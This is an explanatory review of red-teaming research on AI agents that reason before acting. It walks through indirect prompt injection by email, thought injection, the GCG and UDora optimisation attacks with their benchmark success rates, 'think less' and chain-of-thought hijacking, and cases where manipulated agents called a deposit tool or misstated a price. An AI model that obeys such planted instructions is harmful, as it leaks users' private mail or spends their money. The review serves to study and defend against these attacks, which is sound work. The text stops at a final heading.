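# Red-teaming agents that reason before they act: how planning resists and exposes manipulation of their actions

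## How an agent reasons before it acts, and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It searches the web, opens files, sends email or spends money, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is called a reasoning trace, chain of thought or thinking, and can run from one sentence to many pages. The tool call or answer that follows it is the final action, the part that has an effect outside the model. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking such a system to learn how it fails before a malicious attacker does. The written reasoning complicates this work because it comes between whatever the attacker feeds the agent and the action the attacker wants.

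### One turn of an email assistant

A user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to go through the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. The model first writes a little reasoning, concluding that it needs to fetch the unread messages. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives the name of a function and its arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result, here six emails, to the context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next words. The model reasons again, noting that two of the emails are newsletters and that a colleague needs a figure before noon. It calls the tool that sends a reply, reads the confirmation, and writes the user a short summary.

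*Thinking Mode*, a programmers' guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows a run that follows the same pattern. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs today's date and calls a date tool. It then works out that tomorrow is 20 April 2026, calls a weather tool, reasons once more and answers. Even for this simple question, the model reasons three times, twice after new material has entered its context.

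Suppose one of the six emails comes from a stranger who wants the user's private mail. It contains an instruction for the assistant, perhaps invisible to the user, to collect the last five messages in the mailbox and send them to the stranger. This email enters the context the same way as the colleague's and stays there during all of the assistant's later reasoning.

### ReAct, and models trained to reason

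*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the alternation of reasoning and tool calls its usual name and a compact formal description. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c_t*, the record of everything it has observed and done so far, and picks an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, does not affect the outside world or return an observation. It only changes the context to *c_{t+1}* = (*c_t*, thought). A thought is therefore harmless by itself, but every later action depends on a context that includes it, which is why an attacker might target the reasoning.

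Yao and colleagues produced this behaviour by prompting alone. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, one to six worked examples in which people had written their thoughts among their actions. Compared with the same examples without the thoughts, this raised accuracy slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on a question-answering test and from 58.9% to 60.9% on a fact-checking test. ReAct also beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text-based game and by 10 on a simulated shop. Yao and colleagues noted that a person can inspect the thoughts and correct the agent mid-run by editing one. An attacker who can write to the trace could presumably change the agent's actions in the same way.

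Researchers disagree about how much an agent's thoughts affect its actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to how closely the worked examples resemble the problem, and finds that neither the interleaving of thoughts and actions nor the specific content of the guidance explains it. If that is right, a trace can have little effect on the action it accompanies, so attacking the trace or reading it for warnings would achieve less than one might hope. However, the finding comes from prompted models on tasks such as the text game, and may not apply to models that learned to reason in training.

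Those are now the norm. Their developers train them to reason at length without worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, according to the company's guide. Application developers can no longer turn reasoning off on many of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject attempts to do so, according to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, although Claude may still skip the reasoning when a request is simple. GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects a no-reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same restriction, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

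### Who can read the trace, and who can write to it

In a ReAct agent built by prompting, the thoughts are ordinary output, and whoever runs the agent can read all of them. DeepSeek also returns the reasoning text to the developer, in a separate field. OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, return their reasoning text too, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

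The large hosted models reveal less of their reasoning. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the current models, an empty field. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning tokens and supplies a summary on request, and Google Cloud offers summaries for Gemini. A company that builds an email assistant on one of these models can therefore check only a summary of the reasoning for problems, while the firm that hosts the model can check the full text.

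Being able to change a model's reasoning matters as much to an attacker as being able to read it. The model needs its earlier reasoning back between tool calls, so the hosted services provide an encrypted copy that the developer's software returns with the tool result. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes this for Gemini, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Anthropic uses the encrypted copy to verify that Claude produced the reasoning, and its servers ignore any text added to the empty reasoning field. DeepSeek's interface takes the reasoning back as readable text.

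These checks make it hard to forge an entry in the model's reasoning record, but they do little about the stranger's email, which arrives as a tool result. The email's author can still write text that looks like the model's own reasoning, a technique known as thought injection.

### Two attackers

Security work on agents deals with two situations. In the first, the user is the attacker, who types a harmful request, such as to write and send phishing mail, and adds wording that might get it past the model's refusals. When that wording tries to override the application developer's instructions, it is a direct prompt injection. In the second, the user is innocent and the attacker has no access to the conversation, so the attacker puts hostile instructions in something the agent reads. This is indirect prompt injection.

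Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the second idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they noted, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. An application that retrieves outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, since both reach the model as text. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and classified the ways an attacker can deliver an injection. An attacker can plant text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it directly to the target. They were particularly worried about email assistants, because a program that both reads and sends mail could pass the injection on to the next mailbox, like a worm. They also observed that an attacker may not need to specify every step, since a model given only a goal can work out some of them itself.

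Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *UDora*, call the two cases "malicious instruction" and "malicious environment". They demonstrate the second with an attack close to the running example, in which a real assistant, built with Microsoft's AutoGen software, receives an email asking for the user's last five messages. The assistant refused the plain request but complied when the email also contained a string that the researchers had optimised against its reasoning.

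When the user is malicious, the model has to recognise that the user's own goal is harmful. When the attack comes from the stranger's email, the model can compare the email's instructions with the user's request. The user asked it to answer urgent mail, not to send five private messages to an unknown address, and a model that restates its task before acting has a chance to notice the mismatch. Restating the task helps only if the model gives the user's words more weight than the email's. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) gives the intended order of authority as developer, operator (the business deploying the agent), user and, last, the environment. Chu argues that most implementations invert this order in practice by feeding tool results back into the planning step as if they were authoritative.

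Attackers also differ in what they can see of the model. With white-box access, an attacker can see its weights or internal probabilities and use them to calculate how a small change to the hostile text shifts the model's output. Black-box access gives only the outputs, so the attacker has to work by trial and error. Chu adds a gray-box level for someone who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has the whole model or, for real agents, at least the probability of each token it returns. A stranger emailing somebody else's assistant would normally have neither, though they might prepare the email on a model of their own and hope that it also works on the target.

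### Three targets

The most obvious target is the final action. An attack on it aims to make one fixed output likely, without trying to influence the reasoning that comes first. A crude attack puts an instruction in the stranger's email that names the tool to call. A more technical one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method that appends a string to a harmful request and adjusts the string token by token until the model opens its reply with a set phrase of agreement. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this method is poorly suited to agents. First, an agent has learned or been told to reason before acting, so it seldom opens with its action, and the set phrase is an unlikely beginning however good the string. Second, the style of the reply varies with the model, the system prompt and the task, so a phrase written by hand for one agent may be unnatural for another.

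An attacker can instead target the reasoning that leads to the action. The stranger's email might present forwarding messages as a routine part of the job the user requested, so that the model's normal reasoning leads it to the harmful call as a sensible next step. Chu places the weakness in the planning component, which treats its own chain of reasoning as ground truth, and warns that small disturbances at each step can add up to a large deviation. A long trace gives these disturbances more steps to accumulate, but it also gives the model more chances to catch them, and we can't tell from this argument alone which effect is larger.

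An attacker may also want the information in the agent's reasoning, regardless of what the agent does. The hosting companies treat this as a real threat. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and it has a named refusal category for such requests. OpenAI discards stored reasoning in some cases, such as when a conversation moves to another organisation, as one of its safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. That protects the company's model, but users also have private information to protect. An email assistant's reasoning trace will often repeat what the messages contain, so anyone who obtained it could read some of the mail even if the assistant never sent any.

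### Two senses of "expose"

Planning may make the agent more vulnerable because it adds text between request and action that an attacker can influence. It may also make the attack easier to detect. A model that has read the stranger's email might write that a message in the inbox contains a request for private mail and that the user never mentioned this request. A person or monitoring program with access to the trace could then stop the run before the agent sends anything.

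An agent's reasoning can be easy to manipulate, yet its trace can still show where the manipulation occurred. The danger is a manipulated trace that looks innocent. Testing how reasoning affects an agent's resistance to attacks requires comparing how often attacks succeed with more reasoning and with less. Testing whether traces expose attacks requires measuring how many attacks a reader of the traces catches and how many false alarms that reader raises on ordinary mail.

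### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. A case can be a single attempt or a whole test scenario, and the choice can reverse which agent looks safer. Suppose testers write ten scenarios, each with its own mailbox and user request, and try twenty hostile emails in each, for 200 attempts in all. Against agent A, five emails succeed in each of two scenarios, and one succeeds in each of four others. Against agent B, all twenty succeed in one scenario, eight succeed in another, and none succeed in the other eight. Agent A looks safer by attempts, with 14 successes to B's 28, but B looks safer by scenarios, with at least one success in two scenarios to A's six.

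| | Successful attempts | Rate per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success | Rate per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 14 of 200 | 7% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Agent B | 28 of 200 | 14% | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Agent A is twice as safe when measured per attempt but three times as vulnerable when measured per scenario. Both figures are correct, but the per-attempt rate measures the risk from an attacker who gets one try, and the per-scenario rate the risk from one who can keep sending emails until something works.

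Readers also can't convert between the per-attempt and per-scenario rates. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For agent B, with *p* at 14% and *k* at 20, the formula gives about 95%, but the actual rate is 20% because the successful attacks cluster in two scenarios. The formula does show how much the number of attempts matters. A 2% chance per attempt becomes 33% over twenty attempts and 87% over a hundred, so a per-scenario rate means little without the number of attempts. When an adaptive attacker revises each email based on the last response, the attempts are not independent.

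Definitions of success also vary. In the AutoGen demonstration, Zhang and colleagues set out to trigger the tool that fetches emails. A stricter test would count only runs in which the emails reached the attacker.

Published figures differ in all these ways at once. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 48–55% of harmful tasks, and another on which a ReAct agent running GPT-4 was vulnerable 24–47% of the time. The first counts tasks that a malicious user requested and the second counts injections that an innocent user's agent ran into, so comparing their rates doesn't show which danger is greater. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks, they found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer. Kendall's W, which runs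 from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences, since the four tests cover three kinds of risk and a model can be good at resisting one and poor at resisting another. Whatever the cause, a model's low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will have a low rate on another.

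## What theory predicts about longer reasoning

The stranger's email can lead to the same harmful tool call by many routes. The assistant might make the call at once, or write three sentences first, or fill a page with doubts and make it anyway. Each text it could write before acting is a possible trace *r*, with some probability given the context *x*. The probability of an action *a* is therefore a sum over traces:

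P(a|x) = Σ_r P(r|x) P(a|x,r)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes that trace, and the second is the chance that it then takes the action. An immediate reply counts as an empty trace. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a reasoning model the same way in *Self-ReSET*, where the model first draws a trace and then draws an answer that depends on it. Nobody can compute the whole sum, because the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length, but a tester can estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often it takes the action.

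Suppose one attacker optimises a string that makes the harmful call 90% likely if the assistant replies immediately, but the assistant replies immediately only 1% of the time. The string adds 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percentage points, to the total probability of the call, and even a perfect string would add only one point. A second attacker writes an email that leads the assistant to treat the forwarding as part of the job in 30% of its reasoning traces, and 80% of those traces end in the call. The email adds 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points.

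The first attacker could also try to make immediate replies more common. If half of all replies were immediate, the same string would add 45 points. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) call an attempt to cut reasoning short a "think less" attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The second attacker needs the trace to influence the action. If the sceptics about ReAct are right that the trace's content matters little, P(a|x,r) is much the same for every trace, and steering gains almost nothing.

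Longer reasoning could push both of the second attacker's numbers up or down.

### The argument that reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to distinguish data from instructions, and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones, within its context. A specification must exist that sets out what to allow and how to settle conflicts. The model must have learned that specification in training or have it in its context. Finally, the model must be able to apply the specification to each case, including cases unlike anything in its training, because attackers will supply such cases.

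For the email assistant, the first condition means treating the stranger's message as information and not as an order. The second is that somebody has written a rule against sending private mail to addresses the user never named, and the third is that the model has learned it. The fourth requires the model to recognise that an oddly worded request to "archive" five messages falls under that rule. Zaremba and colleagues claim a benefit from extra reasoning only for this last condition. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge, who may rule more reliably with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

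In one example, a model had to multiply 66 by 53 and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker had filled with 22 worked examples that all gave the answer 42. In its reasoning trace, the model considered answering 42, returned to the instruction to ignore the block, then worked through the multiplication and arrived at 3,498. A model that had to answer at once could not have gone back to the instruction.

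Some comparative evidence supports this mechanism. Latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in internal vectors instead of words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds them generally more vulnerable than models that write their reasoning out, and suggests that a written chain leaves room to override an early misleading signal. However, the two kinds of model differ in more than the number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

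Extra reasoning may not help when one of the other conditions fails. A model that mistakes the stranger's text for its own thinking (role confusion) will apply good rules to the wrong facts. If the rules are ambiguous, an attacker can look for a phrasing that arguably breaks none of them. Zaremba and colleagues saw little benefit from extra reasoning in such cases.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the fourth condition has a prerequisite, because a rule helps only if the model can still follow instructions on the attacked input. The researchers altered images so that vision models would repeat hostile text in the picture, and tested the models with and without an instruction to ignore such text. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model that had trained extensively on attacked images. A model with no such training did, if anything,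 slightly worse with the instruction. These were white-box attacks on images, which are far more powerful than a stranger's email, but they suggest that more thought about a rule can't help a model that an attack has already made unable to follow it.

### An attempt at a proof

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to derive the benefit of longer reasoning mathematically. They treat reasoning as a function applied over and over, where each step takes the previous internal state and the original input and produces a new state. They assume that a change in the previous state changes the next one by at most γ times as much, with γ below 1, and that a change in the input changes it by at most *C* times as much. If an attacker changes the input by an amount of size ‖δ‖, the output after *K* steps changes by at most

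(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

where *A* is the largest ratio of output change to input change at the first step. As *K* grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches C/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce the effect of a changed input but can never remove it.

The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. The bound shrinks with *K* only if *A* is larger than C/(1 − γ), but under Wang and colleagues' own assumptions *A* is at most *C*, which is smaller than C/(1 − γ). The bound therefore rises towards its limit as reasoning gets longer. The second half doesn't follow either, since an upper bound above zero is compatible with an effect of zero. Wang and colleagues report experiments that agree with their conclusions, but those used reworded prompts on maths and science questions, not attacks. The derivation is still a useful picture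 of the problem. The influence of any one early step fades, but the input affects every step, as the stranger's email does for as long as it stays in the context.

### The argument that longer reasoning adds risk

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite intuition, that every extra token is another chance for something to go wrong. They define a set of "malicious" tokens, such as a secret string or words that violate a policy. Further reasoning can't remove one of these tokens once it has appeared in a trace, so the chance that a trace contains at least one never falls as the trace grows.

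Suppose also that every token carries a risk of at least *p*, whatever came before it. The formula for repeated attempts on an agent then gives a minimum for a trace of *L* tokens:

P(at least one bad token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With *p* at 0.0001, the bound is about 1% at 100 tokens and 80% at 16,000, the smallest and largest reasoning budgets in Wu and colleagues' main experiments. The bound requires only the floor *p*, so the tokens don't need to be independent.

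### From a bad token to a bad action

The bound applies only to what appears in the trace, and a trace can contain a bad token without leading to a bad action. The number 42 appears several times in the multiplication trace, but the final answer is still correct. An email assistant may well repeat the stranger's address while explaining why it won't write to them. In the sum over traces, the bound limits how many traces are clean but doesn't determine what the model does after the others.

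Wu and colleagues consider bad tokens in the reasoning a lesser practical concern in prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to change the output. The danger is greater when the attacker can read the trace and wants something in it, such as a secret key. It is also greater when a model calls tools while reasoning, because a bad passage can then have an effect before the model has finished thinking.

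The fixed floor is doubtful too. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticise a similar argument about ordinary errors, which holds that a long text is almost certain to go wrong because each token might. They cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and propose that reliability depends mostly on those:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

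Here *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens with error rate *e_key*, and the rest have a much lower error rate, *e_non*, that approaches zero as context builds up. If an agent makes 20 key decisions with a 1% risk of error each and the other tokens carry no risk, the chance of at least one error is 18%, whether the trace has 1,600 tokens or 16,000. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities together on one benchmark. Their account also concerns errors that occur without an attacker, and an attacker would target the key decisions.

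The risk per token might rise with length. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, had models work through long, harmless puzzles before a harmful request and found that an internal signal linked to refusal weakened as the traces grew. Assuming a constant *p* could therefore overestimate the risk from some attacks and underestimate it for others.

The bound also doesn't account for correction, since a trace with one bad token counts as bad no matter what follows. Whether longer reasoning helps depends largely on how often models recover from bad tokens.

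### Derailment and recovery: an illustration

A simple calculation can include both errors and corrections. It is an illustration with invented numbers, which nobody has fitted to a real agent. Suppose that at every step a trace is either on track or hijacked, meaning that it is heading for the attacker's action. A trace that is on track becomes hijacked with probability *h*, the derailment rate, and a hijacked trace gets back on track with probability *c*, the recovery rate. If *s* is the hijacked share at one step, the share at the next is

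s(1 − c) + (1 − s)h

The share stops changing when equal numbers of traces enter and leave the hijacked state, so that *cs* = *h*(1 − *s*). This gives a long-run share of *h*/(*h* + *c*). With *h* at 0.02, the share is 9% if *c* is 0.2 and 80% if *c* is 0.005.

| Steps, starting on track | Hijacked now, c = 0.2 | Hijacked now, c = 0.005 | Hijacked at least once, any c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 18% | 18% |
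| 50 | 9% | 57% | 64% |
| 100 | 9% | 74% | 87% |
| Long run | 9% | 80% | 100% |

The last column is Wu and colleagues' formula with *h* in place of *p*, and recovery does not affect it. It gives the relevant risk for an agent that might do something irreversible at any step, such as sending an email. For an agent that acts only once, after it finishes reasoning, the relevant risk is the share of traces hijacked at that moment.

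In the table, more reasoning never helps, because every trace starts on track. It helps when the share of traces hijacked at the start is above *h*/(*h* + *c*). For example, if an attack makes the harmful call 90% likely after an immediate reply, and the agent must now reason first, the hijacked share starts at 90%. With *c* at 0.2, it falls to 16% in ten steps and eventually to 9%. With *c* at 0.005, it falls only to 88% in ten steps and never below 80%. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning should help most against crude attacks that work on a quick reply, but it could do harm when the model's first reaction is sound and the attack persuades it gradually.

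Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of mathematics to safety in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one, and calculate the chance that the output ever reaches a harmful state. They assume that a refusal is permanent, which amounts to setting *h* to zero once the model has refused. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this assumption in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could turn the rest of the response harmful, even after a long stretch of refusing.

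Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun. Without outside interference, that tendency would make both derailment and recovery rare. Dividing both rates by the same number doesn't change the long-run share of hijacked traces, but traces take much longer to reach it. With *h* at 0.0002 and *c* at 0.002, the long-run share is still 9%, but if 90% of traces start out hijacked, 74% are hijacked after 100 steps. The first few sentences of the trace would then matter far more than its length.

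### How often models recover

The evidence on recovery is mixed, and most of it comes from mathematics problems or chat. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Most of the models could tell that a thought about an unrelated question was unhelpful when asked directly, but they often kept following such thoughts when these appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original level. The researchers read 30 failures of their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. In 28, the model continued in the manner of the planted text. In 29, it paused at least once to check itself but checked only details within the wrong line of thought, so frequent self-checks in a reasoning trace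 are weak evidence of recovery.

It is uncertain how much a prompt to reconsider helps. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to wait and think again, accuracy after incorrect or misdirecting thoughts rose to at most about half its normal level. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Models often correct an error attributed to someone else but miss the same error in their own output, and the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. In the paper's theory, the blind spot exists exactly when an error's influence doesn't die out by itself as the model keeps writing, and a correction marker must exceed a certain strength to overcome it. The two results come from different tests, so they may not conflict, but they give little basis for choosing a single value of *c*.

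Developers may be able to raise the recovery rate. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) argues that models under attack can still produce safe continuations but assign them negligible probability, and finds that intervening in the first few reasoning steps is often enough to restore safe behavior. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues trained models to continue safely from their own unsafe traces. On a set of traces in which the harmful intent enters gradually, two small models that never recovered before this training recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time after it.

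*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both rates. In the study, 48 master's students attacked a small chat model over many turns, and an automatic classifier marked each reply as safe or unsafe. In conversations where the model recovered, unsafe spells lasted 1.63 turns on average and the safe spells that followed lasted 3.69. With a larger classifier, the figures were 2.14 and 2.34. If these averages stand in for 1/c and 1/h, the long-run unsafe share for the same dialogues is 31% with the first classifier and 48% with the second. Both shares are probably too low, because more than half of the conversations with an unsafe reply showed no recovery, and the averages exclude them. A turn of chat is also a much larger unit than a step of reasoning.

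### What researchers would have to measure

To choose between the two arguments, researchers would need derailment and recovery rates for an agent under attack. They could label every step in many runs as on track or hijacked and count the changes from one label to the other. The labels would have to depend on where the reasoning is heading, not the words it contains, or an agent that quotes the hostile email to reject it would count as derailed. They would also have to be very accurate, because a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of clean steps would produce an apparent derailment rate of 0.02 in an agent that never derails.

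Recovery is easier to study if the model starts from a bad trace. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) does this for safety, giving models the beginning of a fluent but flawed trace and examining how they finish. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a more detailed design for mathematics. It cuts a model's wrong solutions to 131 problems at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of their length, and has the model continue 32 times from each cut. The same procedure on hijacked agent traces would show whether recovery becomes harder the further a trace has gone. If it does, it is wrong to assume a single recovery rate, and catching an attack early matters more than reasoning for longer.

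Researchers would also have to set the reasoning budget themselves instead of comparing traces that happened to be long or short. Zaremba and colleagues found that higher budget settings generally made the model safer, but at a given setting, attacks succeeded more often on unusually long traces. This may be because some inputs cause both long reasoning and failure.

At each budget, testers could then record how many traces were hijacked at any point and how many runs ended in the attacker's action. If the number of hijacked traces rises with the budget while the number of runs ending in the attacker's action stays flat or falls, models are recovering faster than they are being hijacked, and Wu and colleagues' bound gives little reason to fear longer reasoning in an agent that acts only at the end. If both numbers rise, the extra reasoning is making the final action less safe.

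## Attacks optimised against the agent's own reasoning

An attacker with white-box access can optimise a hostile text, but must first choose which output the text should make more likely. Early attacks of this kind targeted the first words of the reply. UDora, which Zhang and colleagues used on the email assistant, targets the agent's reasoning instead. They tested the two approaches side by side.

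### Forcing the first words

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that aims for a set opening phrase, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. If *x* is the harmful request with the attacker's suffix and *y_1* … *y_H* are the tokens of the target phrase, which also restates the request, the attacker looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

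L(x) = −log p(y_1, …, y_H | x)

A low loss means the model is likely to begin its reply with exactly this phrase. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening rather than a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the attacker doesn't care which one the model gives. They expected that a model that began by agreeing would go on to comply.

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust the suffix gradually. At each step, GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement tokens are most likely to lower the loss at each position in the suffix. It then computes the true loss for a random sample of these single-token swaps and keeps the best. On Vicuna, an open chat model, this produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Suffixes found on open models also worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

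Those chat models answered immediately, whereas an agent that reasons first seldom opens with the target phrase. A falling loss can hide this. Suppose a suffix raises the probability of the target phrase from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. The loss falls from about 20.7 to 9.2, which looks like good progress, but the agent still starts with its usual reasoning in 9,999 runs out of 10,000.

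The earlier *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) combined GCG with chain-of-thought prompting in chat models. Its attacks transferred to other models about as well as those from GCG alone.

### How UDora works

UDora takes its target from what the agent already writes. The attacker picks a piece of text that should appear in the reasoning, normally the name of the tool they want the agent to call. They run the agent on the hostile input and record its response, along with the probability of each token. They then look for places in the response where the tool's name would fit. The score of position *j* for a name *t* is

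r_j(t) = (m_j + p_j) / (|t| + 1)

where |t| is the length of the name in tokens, *m_j* is the number of its leading tokens that the response already contains from position *j*, and *p_j* is the average probability of those matching tokens and the next token of the name.

Suppose the email assistant writes that it should fetch the unread messages and answer the urgent one, and the attacker wants it to call a tool whose three-token name starts with "fetch". At the word "fetch" in the response, the model gave that token a probability of 0.6 and gave the name's second token a probability of 0.1 of coming next. One token matches and the average probability is 0.35, so the score is (1 + 0.35)/4, or 0.34. At the word "answer", nothing matches and "fetch" had a probability of 0.2, so the score is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A position where the response already contained the whole name, at an average probability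 of 0.9, would score (3 + 0.9)/4, or 0.98.

The attacker overwrites the response at the best position with the tool's name, then adjusts the hostile string to make the name likely there, given the words that come before it. The agent wrote those words itself, so the string only has to change what follows them. The token swaps work as in GCG, except that the attacker uses the position score to choose among them. The attacker then runs the agent again with the new string. The agent's reasoning has probably changed, so the attacker scores the positions again and repeats these steps until the agent calls the tool.

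The attacker can insert the name at several positions, either sequentially or jointly. In sequential mode, the attacker starts with the best position and adds a second only after the agent has begun to write the name at the first by itself. In joint mode, the attacker overwrites all the chosen positions at once. A model readily repeats a name that appears earlier in the altered text, so later positions can give a false signal. Joint mode therefore counts a later position only if the new string also produces the name at every earlier one.

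In Zhang and colleagues' logs, the optimised attacks changed how the agents reasoned. In one run, a user asked whether a colleague was free one afternoon, and the calendar data contained a planted request for a cryptocurrency deposit. At first the agent noted that the request was unrelated to the calendar and ignored it. After the attack was optimised, the agent reasoned that it should make sure the calendar event was not a deposit request, and called the deposit tool to check. In another run, a shopping agent gave the price of some laundry bags as $15.99 and selected them, although they were listed at $22,050.21.

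### The tests on Llama and Ministral

Zhang and colleagues attacked two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B, each with about eight billion parameters and each running as a ReAct agent. GCG, with a fixed opening that led to the target action, had the same number of optimisation steps as UDora. They used three benchmarks:

- **InjecAgent** covers indirect prompt injection. The attacker's instruction sits in the result of the agent's first tool call, with the optimised string after it. Zhang and colleagues used 50 cases of direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 50 of data theft.
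- **WebShop** is a simulated shop. The string goes into the title of a product that doesn't fit the user's request, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks on it. There were 60 cases.
- **AgentHarm** has a malicious user. It provided 44 harmful requests in four versions each, detailed or simple and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for 176 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent doesn't refuse and uses the target tool.

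The table shows the share of cases in which each attack succeeded. On the first two benchmarks, the handwritten attack is an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. On AgentHarm, it is a prompt template that discourages refusal.

| | No attack | Handwritten | GCG | UDora, sequential | UDora, joint | UDora, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama | 0% | 57% | 77% | 93% | 81% | 99% |
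| InjecAgent, Ministral | 0% | 2% | 50% | 55% | 72% | 97% |
| WebShop, Llama | 0% | 8.5% | 15% | 56.75% | 33.25% | 61.75% |
| WebShop, Ministral | 0% | 28.25% | 51.75% | 81.75% | 46.75% | 91.5% |
| AgentHarm, Llama | 39.8% | 80.7% | 60.8% | 86.9% | 89.2% | 97.7% |
| AgentHarm, Ministral | 81.8% | 66.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |

UDora's best result beats GCG's in every row, though by less than a point in the last. The paper's text reports a 46.9% gain over GCG on AgentHarm with Llama, but its table shows 97.7% for UDora and 60.8% for GCG, a gain of 36.9 points.

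On InjecAgent, GCG scored 20 points higher than the plain instruction on Llama and 48 points higher on Ministral, so optimising for a fixed opening can help even against an agent that reasons first. Perhaps a string optimised to put the tool's name in the opening also makes that name more likely later in the response.

### How much of the advantage is real

The last column of the table favours UDora because it counts a case as a success if any combination of mode and number of positions worked. UDora had two modes, each with one to four positions, while GCG had no such set of variants. An attack that works 77% of the time would reach 95% with two independent tries. UDora's tries aren't independent, but having more of them still makes the comparison with GCG unfair.

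The 93% for sequential mode on InjecAgent combines the best result for direct harm (90%, with four positions) with the best for data theft (96%, with one). Zhang and colleagues' breakdown for Llama shows that, with any fixed number of positions, sequential mode reaches 88–92%, which is 11 to 15 points above GCG's 77%. Joint mode reaches 75–81%, so it doesn't clearly beat GCG. AgentHarm provides much stronger evidence of an advantage over GCG, since all eight settings beat it on Llama by 20 to 28 points.

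Some of these differences may be noise. When there is only one position to fill, the two modes as described do the same thing at least until the agent first writes the name, yet they scored 92% and 81% on InjecAgent. This unexplained 11-point gap between nearly identical methods is a reason for caution in interpreting other gaps of that size.

For InjecAgent, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases in which the agent ignored the bare instruction, so the success rate without an attack is 0% by construction. This selection applies equally to GCG and UDora, but it means that 99% is not the share of all injections that would succeed. They also judged only the first malicious step, although stealing data takes two steps, retrieving it and sending it.

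### The model that skipped its reasoning

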